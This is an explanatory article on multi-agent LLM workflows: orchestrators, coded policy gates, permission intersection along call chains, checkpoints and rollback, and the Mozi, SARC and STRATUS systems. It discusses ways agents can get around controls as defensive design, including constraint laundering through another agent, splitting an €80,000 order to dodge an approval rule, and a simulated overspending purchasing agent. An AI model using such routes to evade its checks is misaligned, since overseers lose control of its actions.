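# Orchestrators and specialist agents in multi-step LLM workflows: policy enforcement, local authority and rollback

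## How an orchestrated workflow is built and where it can fail

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To make one do work, developers give it instructions and connect it to tools, which are outside functions such as a database search or a bank transfer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines an agent by its model, tools and instructions. Many jobs that companies now give to agents have several steps, each depending on the ones before it. Developers can give the whole workflow to one agent, or give each kind of step to its own step agent, with instructions and tools for that step only. A team of step agents needs an orchestrator, the component that decides which step runs next, which agent runs it and when the workflow ends.

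Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, lists several benefits of dividing work among agents: simpler prompts, easier testing and the freedom to use a different model for each step. It also advises using a single agent wherever one can do the job reliably, because the overhead of running several often exceeds the benefit. Whether the benefits outweigh the overhead is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle because multi-agent systems usually come with checks, retries and ways of undoing work, most of which would help a single agent too.

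### One invoice, three designs

In a hypothetical example, a company receives a €4,800 invoice from a supplier of office chairs. Someone has to read it, match it to the order, check it against the company's spending rules, pay it and report the payment to the accounts department. People did this work under strict rules long before LLMs. Under Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*, the finance office pays for goods only when the invoice, the purchase order and a signed receiving report agree. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids letting one employee issue the order, match the documents and authorise the payment.

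A monolithic agent does without that last precaution. It does all five steps in a single context (the text the model has as input at a given moment) and holds every tool, including the one that moves money. One advantage is that if page two of the invoice mentions a new bank account, the note is still in the context when the time comes to pay. But the agent also decides everything, including whether to consult the spending rules. The context also keeps growing, and Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-Code* that a long job eventually forces the software to cut or summarise the history, and that the model's accuracy falls well before the context is full.

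In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the order of the steps in advance, and no component can change or repeat them at run time. An LLM may do the work inside each step. This works well for ordinary invoices. It is a poor fit when 38 chairs arrive instead of 40 and the workflow needs to go back and ask the supplier for a corrected invoice. Microsoft advises against the pattern when a workflow needs backtracking, or when nothing would stop later steps from building on poor early output.

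With an orchestrator and five step agents, the job might divide like this:

| Component | What it receives | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The request, a short result from each step, the remaining budget | Which step runs next, whether a step runs again, when the workflow ends |
| Reading agent | The invoice file | Which supplier, amount and account number the invoice shows, or that it is illegible |
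| Matching agent | Those details, the order, the receiving report | Whether they agree; it may halt the workflow if they do not |
| Rules agent | The matched invoice, the spending rules | Whether to approve, refuse or ask a manager; it may freeze an approved record |
| Payment agent | The approved record, the bank tool | Whether to send the payment, but not how much or to whom |
| Reporting agent | The approved record, the bank's receipt | The wording of the report |

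For the five step agents, the right-hand column lists their local authority, meaning the decisions each may take without asking the orchestrator. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) argues that reliability comes chiefly from arrangements like this, more than from the quality of the model. Narrow permissions keep a reasoning error from becoming an incident. For example, the reading agent may misread an invoice, but it has no means of paying anyone.

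All messages in this design run between the orchestrator and one step agent at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this layout hub-and-spoke in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. It gives the company one place to track progress and enforce a budget, but it also creates a single point of failure. If the orchestrator divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects all later steps, and the step agents generally have too little information about the whole job to notice.

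Suppose the matching agent returns "order approved", and the orchestrator mistakes this for approval under the spending rules and skips the rules agent. The payment agent receives the record, sees nothing wrong in its own context, and pays. It would have stopped the error if it had been authorized to halt whenever a record arrived without the rules agent's approval attached. Local authority can therefore protect a workflow from the orchestrator's mistakes, provided the designer puts it at the right step.

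Even when nothing goes wrong, dividing work among agents takes extra tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), messages and time. This is called coordination overhead, and researchers have since measured it directly. Short summaries also lose information, so the reading agent may never pass on the note about the new bank account.

### An LLM or a program in charge

AWS's guidance *Workflow for orchestration* describes the orchestrator as an agent that uses an LLM to plan the job, break it up and delegate the parts. Ordinary code can also fill this role, and Qi and colleagues argue that it should whenever the job's structure is known in advance.

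They start from the observation that looping, branching and sequencing have exact right answers. A programming language carries out these operations exactly, while an LLM samples each decision from a probability distribution, so every decision has some chance of being wrong, and these chances compound over a long run. Their example is a task that involves fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A three-line loop handles it, but an LLM in charge of the same loop may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop early.

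Rules, too, are more reliable in a program than in a prompt. If "Never pay before the spending check" is written in a prompt, the model may not follow it, especially if the prompt contains twenty other rules. A program can enforce the order by running the payment code only after the check.

Orchestrating a workflow in code seems to guarantee that a check runs, but how much this matters depends on the workflow's length. If an LLM orchestrator gets 99.9% of its control decisions right, it will make every decision correctly 99.5% of the time in a workflow with five of them, but only 37% of the time in one with a thousand. Code doesn't guarantee that the check's result is correct, so if an LLM does the checking, its verdict can still be wrong.

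Qi and colleagues tested their agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. With the loop in code and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the agent succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. But their design also changes the context the model receives at each call, so control flow may not explain the whole gap.

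An orchestrator written in code can still ask an LLM to choose the next stage from options the developer wrote, or let the LLM explore inside a loop with a capped number of steps. Qi and colleagues concede that an LLM orchestrator may still suit open-ended research, where nobody knows the stages beforehand. Current products support both kinds of orchestrator. Mattson (2026), an engineer at Microsoft, recommends the sequential or concurrent patterns of the company's agent framework where the workflow should stay deterministic. For jobs that one would not trust to a hand-wired pipeline, Mattson recommends the framework's "magentic" pattern, in which a manager agent writes and revises its own task list. For the invoice, it looks best to have code run the steps in their normal order and an LLM handle the case where 38 chairs arrive.

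### What happens at the payment step

A policy is a rule about which actions are allowed, by whom and under what conditions. For example, a policy might require a manager's approval for any invoice above €5,000. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) requires a gateway between the LLM and every action with outside effects, so that the model can never call the bank directly to pay an invoice.

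Alenezi also sketches a loop in which the LLM proposes a step, software checks it against the policies and repairs it if it breaks one, a tool carries it out, and the system records the result. After a set number of rounds, the loop stops safely and escalates. In the sketch, a repaired proposal is executed without a second check, so the gateway has to catch any bad repair.

Once the rules agent approves the invoice, it freezes the record. Later agents can read the payee, account and amount but can't change them, which prevents the payment agent from altering an account number in a mistaken attempt to fix it. If the bank's details for the supplier then differ from the frozen ones, the payment agent should halt until someone resolves the conflict. In Nowaczyk's version of a safe halt, the agent takes no outside action, gives a short explanation and immediately passes the case to a human.

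Sending the money is the commit, the point at which a step's effects become final. Microsoft calls the corresponding step the "pivot" in its description of the Saga pattern, an older method for long transactions across several services. Once the pivot succeeds, the earlier steps can no longer be undone.

Suppose the reporting agent crashes just after the payment. The orchestrator then performs a rollback to a checkpoint, a state of the workflow saved just before the payment. This restores the agents' memory, but the €4,800 is still in the supplier's account. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the manual for this function in its agent development kit, a rewind restores the state of the session and the model "effectively forgets" what came after, but restoring any external system is the developer's responsibility. A rollback can be partial even on a single computer. Anthropic's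 coding agent Claude Code can rewind edits made with its own file tools, but not changes that a shell command made to the same files.

Restoring an agent's memory to a point before a payment can make it pay twice. The restored context shows the approved invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again and the company loses €9,600. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent against a simulated bank. The agent repeated the payment in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that did not. The usual protection is to record the payment outside the memory that rollback restores, under a reference number chosen before the first attempt, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request. Engineers call an operation idempotent when running it twice has the same effect as running it once.

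Getting the money back takes compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that compensation may not return a system to its original state and can itself fail, so the software should record its progress and sometimes hand the matter to a person. For example, Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action* explains that reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on the books, and that the reversal can fail if the recipient has already withdrawn the money. Instant payments over the American networks RTP and FedNow, however, are final and irrevocable, according to Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*.

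The practical advice is to put the hardest action to reverse last, after every important check has passed, and some agent systems now hold such actions back automatically. Rollback of any kind is still rare in the research literature. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on agents that keep state over time and counts only 27 with a rollback mechanism, even though its search deliberately favoured work on rollback. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it used.

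### What a checker adds, in numbers

Suppose each of the five invoice steps is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one invoice in four would contain an error from at least one step.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one rerun. A step succeeds at the first attempt in 95% of cases. Of the 5% that fail, the checker catches four fifths, and the rerun puts 95% of those right:

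0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

If each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, all five succeed about 94% of the time, so the failure rate falls from 23% to 6%. Each step takes 1.04 runs on average, so the whole invoice takes 5.2 runs instead of 5, plus the checks. The checks add more work than the reruns. If each check takes half as much work as a run, five checks add the equivalent of 2.5 runs, while the reruns add only 0.2.

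Qi and colleagues object that every retry is itself a sampled decision, so retries lower the error rate per step without bounding the error over a long run. If each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, a fifty-step run succeeds only 55% of the time, though without the checker it would succeed only 8% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the checker errs independently of the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues call it monoculture collapse when agents built on the same or similar models share blind spots. In their invented example, five fraud-detection agents derived from one base model all miss the same scheme, and their agreement is mistaken for confidence. Similarly, if a model misreads a faint decimal comma on an invoice, a checker running on the same model may well misread it too. If shared blind spots cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, each step succeeds 96.9% of the time and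 the whole workflow about 85%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the rerun may repeat the mistake as well. Two copies of one model therefore don't count as two employees in the sense of the Georgia manual. Using a different model for the checker helps only in part, since different models often learn from overlapping data. A few lines of code that add up the invoice would fail in different places than a model does.

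Checkers also reject correct results. If they reject 10% of them, the average rises to about 1.14 runs per step and overall success falls to 92%, which a company could accept. But if each rejection halts the workflow until a person reviews it, 41% of the invoices that every agent handled correctly would wait in a queue.

An error in one step can also spread to later steps. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads 10.5K units as 105K, after which a purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units and a planning agent rearranges the factory to match. A checker at the third step may notice a problem, but rerunning that step on the same bad input won't fix it, so the workflow has to return to the step where the error began.

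Checking individual steps doesn't catch a mistake in the orchestrator's plan. If the plan is right 95% of the time, the 94% success rate falls to about 89%.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents. A monolithic agent also reaches 94% with the same checker after each step and the same allowance of one rerun. Evidence for the modular design therefore has to separate the effect of using many agents from the effect of checks and rollback. Testing the first means comparing many agents with a single agent, using the same model, checks and computing budget. Testing the second means comparing workflows with and without checks and rollback, keeping the number of agents the same. If an experiment compares a team that has a checker with a monolithic agent that has none, the team's advantage could come entirely from the checker.

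## Policy checks before each step: SDOF and Mozi

The checker in the last calculation examines a step's result after the step has run, which is too late for a payment. A policy check has to run before the action, where the step agent can't skip it. An agent can ignore its own prompt, so designers put these checks in the component that hands out work, in the list of tools each agent receives, or in the tools themselves.

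### Dispatch by workflow stage

SDOF, an orchestration system from May 2026, restricts dispatch by workflow stage. It uses a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and permits only certain moves out of each, and it checks preconditions before a step starts. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, also controls its agents with a state machine. For the office-chair invoice, a design of this type might look as follows:

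| State | Step the orchestrator may dispatch | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Read | The file opens |
| Read | Match | The order number exists |
| Matched | Check the spending rules | The receiving report is attached |
| Approved | Pay | The amount equals the frozen amount, and the budget covers it |
| Paid | Report | The bank's receipt is attached |

A step may start only if it is on the list for the current state and its precondition is true. If the orchestrator again wrongly treats "order approved" as approval under the spending rules and tries to dispatch the payment agent, the invoice is still in the state "Matched", where payment isn't on the list. The software therefore blocks the step before the payment agent receives anything, even if no agent detects the error. The preconditions catch problems that the state alone doesn't show, such as an approved invoice from a department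 that has since run out of money.

A precondition check is only as reliable as the data it uses. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) applies coded precondition checks to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and evaluates every check against a single snapshot of the system's state. This guarantees that the rules allowed the action under that snapshot, but not that the action succeeded or had the intended physical effect. Relying on a snapshot can also cause errors in an office. If a department has €5,000 left and two invoices for €4,800 each pass the budget check against the same snapshot, the company pays both and overspends by €4,600. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money when it checks the budget.

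*SafeOrchestrate* also checks an action against the other rules in force, since an action can meet its own precondition and still conflict with another rule. But when one rule triggers several actions together, such as "once an invoice is approved, pay it and close the order", the current version checks only the precondition.

Another approach is to hide impossible steps from the model before it chooses. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) does this for a system with ten skills, which are packaged procedures that an LLM can start in response to a message. Each skill already contains conditions under which it stops partway. A gate checks those conditions beforehand and removes any skill that would stop. The model then picks from the remaining skills, answers from a knowledge base or asks for clarification. The gate needs no training examples, and it blocks a skill exactly when the skill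 would have failed, provided that both use the same conditions and up-to-date data. A developer who changes a skill without updating the gate breaks this guarantee, and no error message appears. The simulated factory discussed later also filters out tools that aren't valid at a given moment.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing rules while agents run, makes the response to a refusal part of each rule. Breaking a hard rule aborts the run. An escalation rule suspends the action and asks a person to approve, change or deny it. If the person denies it, the agent plans again. If the person doesn't answer within a set time, this also counts as a denial, but the run ends. A changed action goes through the gate again, a second check that Alenezi's loop, described earlier, lacks.

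### Mozi's supervisor and workers

Drug discovery is a long chain of dependent steps. Researchers pick a protein involved in a disease (the target), look for molecules that bind to it (hits), develop the better hits into leads and then optimise the leads. If an LLM picks an irrelevant variant of the protein at the start, it can waste hours of computing in later steps. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this work with an LLM supervisor as orchestrator and two kinds of step agent, a research worker and a computation worker. Each worker has its own prompt and context.

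The supervisor runs a bounded loop:

1. It classifies the request. A direct question gets an immediate answer, and a simple task goes to one worker for one run.
2. For a complex request, it writes a plan with as few steps as possible, within a budget of K steps.
3. A worker carries out the next step, with the results of the earlier steps in its context.
4. The supervisor reflects on the completed and remaining steps. It then continues, stops because it has enough information, or rewrites the rest of the plan.
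5. It combines the results into an answer.

When a step fails or returns too little, the supervisor is supposed to replan. For example, if no usable structure exists for the chosen protein, it could add a step to look for a related one. How strictly K limits this loop depends on the implementation, because the published pseudocode applies the budget to the supervisor's first plan but shows no such check when replanning adds steps.

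Reflection here means prompting the supervisor to correct itself, with no separate critic. The supervisor may therefore repeat a mistake from its plan when it judges that plan. It can also decide too early that it has enough information and skip a step that would have exposed a problem.

In Mozi's strict mode, which is meant for production, code removes every tool outside a worker's role from its tool list, so the restrictions don't depend on the supervisor's judgement. A research worker can't start a docking run, a compute-heavy simulation of how well molecules fit a protein, because the docking tool isn't on its list. Permissive mode, which is for debugging, gives every worker all the tools.

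For long jobs, Cao and colleagues use a second layer of prewritten workflows, one for each of the four stages from target to optimised lead. Code in these workflows checks and cleans the data between steps, for instance by repairing a protein file before docking. At certain points a workflow pauses for an expert, who can approve or reject a result, correct a parameter or roll back to an earlier state. In Mozi, an LLM therefore chooses the route for open-ended requests, while code fixes the order of steps within each stage.

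### What Mozi's evaluation measured

Cao and colleagues assembled PharmaBench, a set of 88 tasks, and compared Mozi with Biomni, an existing biomedical agent that tends to write its own analysis code. They ran both systems on the same two open models:

| Model and system | Multiple choice | Classification | Regression error (8 tasks, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Biomni | 1 of 26 | 23 of 54 | 1.433 |
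| Qwen3-30B, Mozi | 2 of 26 | 25 of 54 | 1.420 |
| Qwen3-235B, Biomni | 4 of 26 | 20 of 54 | 1.599 |
| Qwen3-235B, Mozi | 6 of 26 | 33 of 54 | 1.169 |

With the smaller model, Mozi answers 27 of the 80 multiple-choice and classification tasks correctly and Biomni answers 24. With the larger model, Mozi answers 39 and Biomni 24, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Almost all of that difference comes from classification tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic, which depend heavily on calling the right prediction tool with the right inputs.

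On 28 drug-discovery questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Mozi got four to six right, depending on the model. Biomni got five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With Qwen3-30B, the only model common to several of the systems, Mozi and the agent STELLA each got four and Biomni got three. A difference of one question in 28 is very weak evidence that one system is better than another.

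These results compare whole systems. Mozi and Biomni differ in their tools, prompts, division into agents and rules, and the benchmark doesn't vary these separately, so a single agent with Mozi's tools and prewritten workflows might have done as well. Cao and colleagues note that the total score mixes the model's knowledge, the robustness of the tool interfaces and the quality of orchestration. They scored correct answers and didn't count attempts to use a forbidden tool, so the results also don't show whether strict mode prevented any harmful or wasteful action.

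The paper's abstract nevertheless says the design can "completely mitigate error accumulation". The evidence for long workflows is three case studies, on Crohn's disease, Parkinson's disease and sepsis, each lasting 35 to 49 minutes. None has a comparison run without the controls. They do show some of the mechanisms working. In the sepsis run, the workflow caught seven failed docking calculations, ranked the affected molecules lower and continued without a restart. In the Parkinson's run, an expert overrode the software's choice of where on the protein a drug should bind.

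The same run found risks of heart and liver toxicity across its whole set of improved molecules. It passed the molecules on with penalty scores, and the next stage searched for a safer structure. This check changed a ranking without halting anything. That is reasonable while the molecules exist only in a computer, but an unapproved payment should be blocked. The final candidates' promising scores are predictions that have not been tested in a laboratory.

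Some reported failures are evidence against the claim about error accumulation. After a failed tool call, the computation worker tends to repeat the same call and get stuck. It also struggles to choose a tool when the list is very long, and workers running on open models invent parameters that a tool doesn't have. Replanning by the supervisor doesn't obviously help a stuck worker, because reflection begins only when the worker returns. Code that stops the worker after three identical calls would help, but it would help a monolithic agent just as much.

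### Authority along a chain of calls

Limiting each agent's tools leaves a way around the limits if agents can call one another. A research worker without a docking tool could ask the computation worker to dock on its behalf. Besanson's rule for this case is that an agent acts with only the authority that every caller above it shares. If p₀ is the person who made the request and p₁ to p_k are the agents in the chain, then the authority at the end of the chain is

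auth_k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(p_k)

where ∩ means the permissions that the sets have in common. Adding one more agent means intersecting with one more set. The result can lose permissions but never gain any, so authority can narrow along the chain and never widen.

Suppose the head of accounts asks the workflow to pay an invoice, and the payment agent then finds the account number unreadable and calls the reading agent for help:

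| Caller | Its own authority | Authority at this point in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts | Read invoices, edit supplier records, pay up to €20,000 | The same |
| Orchestrator | Read invoices, pay up to €10,000 | Read invoices, pay up to €10,000 |
| Payment agent | Pay up to €50,000 | Pay up to €10,000 |
| Reading agent | Read invoices | None |

The payment agent can pay the €4,800. It can't pay an invoice for €12,000, even though its own limit and that of the head of accounts are higher, because the orchestrator's limit is €10,000. When the payment agent calls the reading agent, the workflow aborts because the intersection of permissions is empty, since the payment agent may not read invoices and the reading agent may not pay them.

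That abort blocks a harmless request, and the narrower the step agents' permissions, the fewer useful requests they can make of each other. The remedy is for the payment agent to halt and return the problem to the orchestrator, which can then call the reading agent itself, through a chain in which every caller is allowed to read invoices. The rule therefore suits a hub-and-spoke layout much better than one in which agents call each other freely.

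An empty intersection is also an extreme case. The intersection for the €12,000 invoice isn't empty, so the workflow continues and something else has to refuse the payment. Besanson assigns this check to the tool, which must apply the authority of the whole chain. If the bank tool checks only the payment agent's own login, it will allow any payment up to €50,000, regardless of the formula.

Rules need similar treatment, or an agent could pass forbidden work to another agent that has no rule against it. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. Under the framework, a called agent inherits the caller's rules. If it lacks the information to evaluate a rule, the last agent in the chain that has the information evaluates that rule. For example, if only the orchestrator can see the remaining budget, it checks the budget before dispatching the payment agent.

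The guarantee against widening applies only to delegation down the chain. When several people have a say over one action, Besanson by default requires all of them to authorise it, but a designer can declare that any one of them is enough. For example, any senior clinician may be allowed to approve an emergency exception. This widens the authority at the top of the chain, which delegation then narrows.

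### Can a sampled decision guarantee a rule?

A stricter version of Qi and colleagues' case for code, introduced earlier, applies to rules. Guaranteeing a rule means that no run ever breaks it. If only an LLM's sampled choice prevents a forbidden step, a better model or prompt makes a violation less likely but can't rule it out.

Qi and colleagues apply the argument to planning and output formats as well as to retries. If the model writes a plan before acting, the plan is itself sampled, and the system will follow it even if it is bad. This applies to Mozi's supervisor. Forcing the output into a fixed format ensures that the instruction is well formed, but it may still skip a step.

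They also argue that as the list of rules grows, models stop following the rules about order first. One of their own coding agents has instructions that cover naming, documentation and sequence, such as running the code checker before saving any change. Unlike a naming rule, which applies to whatever the model is writing, a sequence rule depends on which stage the job has reached, and a state machine records that stage.

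The argument is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that the program should be the orchestrator. A coded gate in front of the payment tool guarantees "never pay before the spending check" whoever is orchestrating, because it refuses every payment proposed too early. But a gate can't make something happen. "Report every payment to accounts" fails if the LLM stops after paying, so to guarantee that rule, code has to start the reporting step. Computer scientists call rules that forbid an event safety properties and rules that require one liveness properties. An LLM orchestrator is compatible only with guarantees of safety properties.

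*Faramesh* (2026) argues that ordering the steps and validating the plan both happen before the action, so neither can replace a decision at the moment of execution about whether to allow it. This argument applies to coded orchestrators too. The paper concludes that orchestration layers can't refuse an action at execution time. That goes too far for an orchestrator that makes the tool calls itself, since it can decline to make one. The concern is more justified where an agent has another way to reach the tool.

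Besanson accordingly ranks the places where a rule can be enforced. The prompt is the weakest, and a legal requirement that exists only there "is not a constraint; it is an aspiration". Code in the orchestrator is better, but an agent may find a path around it. A tool that refuses forbidden actions is stronger still, and controls outside the agent's process, such as the permissions on a bank account, are the strongest. Rules in the prompt remain useful because an agent that knows them proposes fewer forbidden actions, which means fewer refusals.

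### Rules that somebody foresaw

The obvious reply to all this is that coded rules cover only the situations somebody thought of. Besanson's own experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. It simulates a purchasing agent that handles 1,000 orders per run, over 50 runs, and has an incentive to spend as much as possible. Orders above €50,000 need approval, new suppliers need a review, and spending should slow down once the total for 24 hours reaches €475,000. The averages per run were:

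| Controls | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Orders over the 24-hour threshold | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text output | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| One coded rule for large orders | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| Coded rules for large orders and new suppliers | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
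| SARC, with all three rules | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

A single if-statement stopped every unapproved large order, as did the full framework. It did almost nothing about new suppliers because nobody had written a rule for them. Each improvement down the table comes from adding a rule. Besanson attributes the fall in spending overages to the slowdown rule and expects any system with the same rule to achieve something similar. The experiment doesn't test a version with the rules only in a prompt, so it doesn't measure how much worse that would be. It also involves only one agent, so it doesn't test the formula for delegated authority.

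Besanson then made the enforcement imperfect. When the rule for large orders missed 10% of violations and the enforcement software failed 5% of the time, 3.66 unapproved large orders got through per run. That is close to the expected number, since those error rates let through 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, of violations, and 14.5% of 26.8 is 3.9. The remaining violations therefore seem to depend on both the enforcement errors and the number of opportunities for violation. If the company received twice as many large orders, about twice as many unapproved ones should get through. Besanson concludes that the number of opportunities doesn't matter, but the experiment kept that number constant and so couldn't show this.

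Random misses are also easier to tolerate than a gap in the rule itself. An agent that wants to buy €80,000 of furniture could place two orders of €40,000, and both would pass the approval rule every time. The 24-hour threshold wouldn't catch them either unless other spending was already high. Guaranteeing that the code enforces the rule as written wouldn't close this gap.

Whether an unforeseen case causes harm depends on the code's default. If the rules list only forbidden actions, the code allows any unforeseen action. Listing permitted actions instead, as Mozi's strict mode does for tools, blocks unforeseen actions but also some legitimate work. It can still let through a permitted action that is harmful in a way the rules didn't anticipate, such as a payment to a fraudster's account that is within every limit.

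Qi and colleagues partly address this. In their design, the model chooses between stages and can also write a new function when an old one fails its tests. The system adopts the new function as permanent code only if it passes, but the tests again cover only what their writers foresaw.

A more promising arrangement lets the LLM halt an action that the coded rules allow, but never permit one that they forbid. The LLM's judgement then works much like an extra caller in Besanson's formula. An agent that notices the new bank account on page two of the invoice can stop the payment even if no rule covers bank accounts, and a manipulated or mistaken agent still can't make a payment that the rules forbid. Besanson is wary of using LLM calls as checks because they're slow and bring back the randomness that the check is meant to control. In this arrangement, though, the randomness can only cause extra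 halts.

Those halts go to human reviewers, whose time is limited. The simulation sends about 160 cases per 1,000 orders to two reviewers, who spend six minutes on each, or 16 hours of work. The reviewers are busy 42% of the time at the simulated workload, and a case waits a little over a minute on average under the standard queueing formula that Besanson uses. When they are busy 79% of the time, the average wait reaches ten minutes, which is the limit in Besanson's sample specification for large orders. After that, the software refuses the order without human review.

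## Repairing cloud services with an undo agent: STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries a repair on a broken web service, tests the result and reverses the repair if it fails. Checking an action before it runs works less well for these repairs than for payments, where the system knows the amount and the payee in advance. A sensible repair command may fix the fault, do nothing or make matters worse, and often the only way to find out is to run it.

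STRATUS does the job of a site reliability engineer, the person a company calls when its online service goes down. It works on Kubernetes, software that runs a service's many small programs across a cluster of machines and restarts them when they crash. Four step agents share the work:

| Agent | What it reads | What it may change | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs, records of user requests, the state of the cluster | Nothing | A report that something has failed |
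| Diagnosis | The same data and the detection agent's report | Nothing | The likely location and cause |
| Mitigation | The diagnosis and the live system | The system, through permitted commands | An attempted repair, ready for testing |
| Undo | The record of the mitigation agent's changes | The system, but only to reverse those changes | The system as it was before the attempt |

The orchestrator is a state machine in ordinary code, and LLMs work only inside the steps. Chen and colleagues chose not to let the agents converse or debate, because an outage needs a quick response and free conversation makes safety hard to reason about.

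### One failure, two attempts

In one published run, the benchmark removes a hotel-booking site and reinstalls it without its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes should give each database. Six databases can't start, and programs that depend on them crash. STRATUS is told as part of the task that something is wrong, so it doesn't use its detection agent.

The diagnosis agent reads the records of failed requests and identifies two possible sources of the problem, the site's location lookup and recommendation services, but doesn't find the cause. The mitigation agent investigates the recommendation service first, finds nothing it can fix and submits its work without having changed anything. All 117 test requests fail. It then checks the location lookup service and finds that the database behind it is waiting for a storage class called "geo-storage", which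 doesn't exist.

The agent's first command to create the class is malformed and fails a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out. The next command works, but it configures the class to use disks from Amazon's cloud, which this test cluster can't supply. The agent sees that the class now exists, concludes that it is correct and attributes the problem to the part of Kubernetes that allocates disks. When the attempt ends, 63 of 117 test requests still fail.

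The orchestrator now has an LLM write a short reflection on the failed attempt and starts the undo agent, which deletes the faulty storage class. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk provider of an existing storage class, so the correct command would have failed in the next attempt if the faulty class had still been there.

For the second attempt, the diagnosis agent rereads the request records, and the mitigation agent receives its findings, the reflection and a list of remaining problems. The reflection mostly repeats the wrong theory. But when the mitigation agent lists the cluster's storage classes, it is no longer misled by the faulty one it created. It sees that all six classes are missing and that the cluster uses local disks, and it creates the six correctly. Some databases are still starting when it finishes. The orchestrator waits five minutes and sends another 117 requests,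 and none fails.

### The no-regression rule

Under Chen and colleagues' safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, an attempted repair must not leave the system worse than it was before. Each attempt is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either accepts or reverses as a whole.

"Worse" needs a number, so the paper defines the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

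where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service promises (such as a maximum response time) and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

A transaction starts by recording the current state, s_pre, as a checkpoint. The mitigation agent then runs its commands, which leave the system in a state s_post. The transaction commits if the system hasn't crashed and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores s_pre.

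Let b be the severity when the failure was first detected. STRATUS guarantees that μ(s) ≤ b for every state s the system is in between transactions. The proof is by induction from the first state, which has severity b. No later step ends with higher severity than it started with, because reading changes nothing, a committed transaction ends at the same or lower severity, and a reversed transaction ends exactly where it started.

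The proof needs three assumptions:

- Only one agent may change the system at a time. A lock enforces this, and code stops the detection and diagnosis agents from issuing any command that changes the system.
- The undo agent restores the recorded state exactly.
- A transaction contains at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K at 20, because success rates barely rose once agents had about 15 steps.

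Exact reversal is the hardest of these to achieve. STRATUS is supposed to refuse any command that can't be undone, or replace it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Coded rules also block the deletion of a namespace, which would remove a whole group of programs and settings. They reject interactive sessions and commands chained into a script, since code can check a single command far more easily than a script. The rules also save time, because without them 10.5% of the commands that STRATUS issued with GPT-4o would have hung.

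The guarantee does not cover harm that occurs before the undo agent restores the service. In one of the paper's examples, an agent shuts down a program, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo agent returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues call the states in between hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers would notice the doubled severity. The limit of 20 commands restrains this harm only loosely, because a single command can take a service offline.

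The rule also accepts an attempt that achieves nothing, since equal severity is enough to commit. In the hotel run, the first attempt apparently made nothing worse, and fewer requests failed at the end than at the start, so the formal rule would probably have accepted it and kept the faulty storage class. The working system reversed it because the service still failed its tests. Undoing every attempt that doesn't fix the problem is stricter than the proof requires, and it made the second attempt possible.

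### Reversing the changes and knowing when to stop

STRATUS saves each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the command changed, so that the undo agent can reverse the latest change first. If the agent alters a program's settings twice and then deletes a running copy of it, the undo agent restores the copy, then the settings after the first alteration, then the original settings. SagaLLM, a system for planning tasks such as travel, also cancels bookings in reverse order.

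Kubernetes makes undoing a change fairly simple. An engineer declares how the cluster should look and the software works towards that description, so reversing a change usually means declaring the old description again. The rest of the cluster stays as it is. Rollback here returns the system to the original failure, so the service still needs a repair.

The undo agent makes hardly any decisions. In the hotel run, an LLM calls the rollback tool, which reverses one command, then calls it again and gets the result that nothing is left to reverse. A short loop in code would do the same, with no risk of stopping early. Chen and colleagues admit that their undo agent is "arguably not intelligent" and keep it separate so that it can later choose which changes to reverse. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), ordinary software handles rollback for a repair agent.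 It saves the cluster's state before a risky change, monitors the service for some seconds and restores the saved state if the service gets worse.

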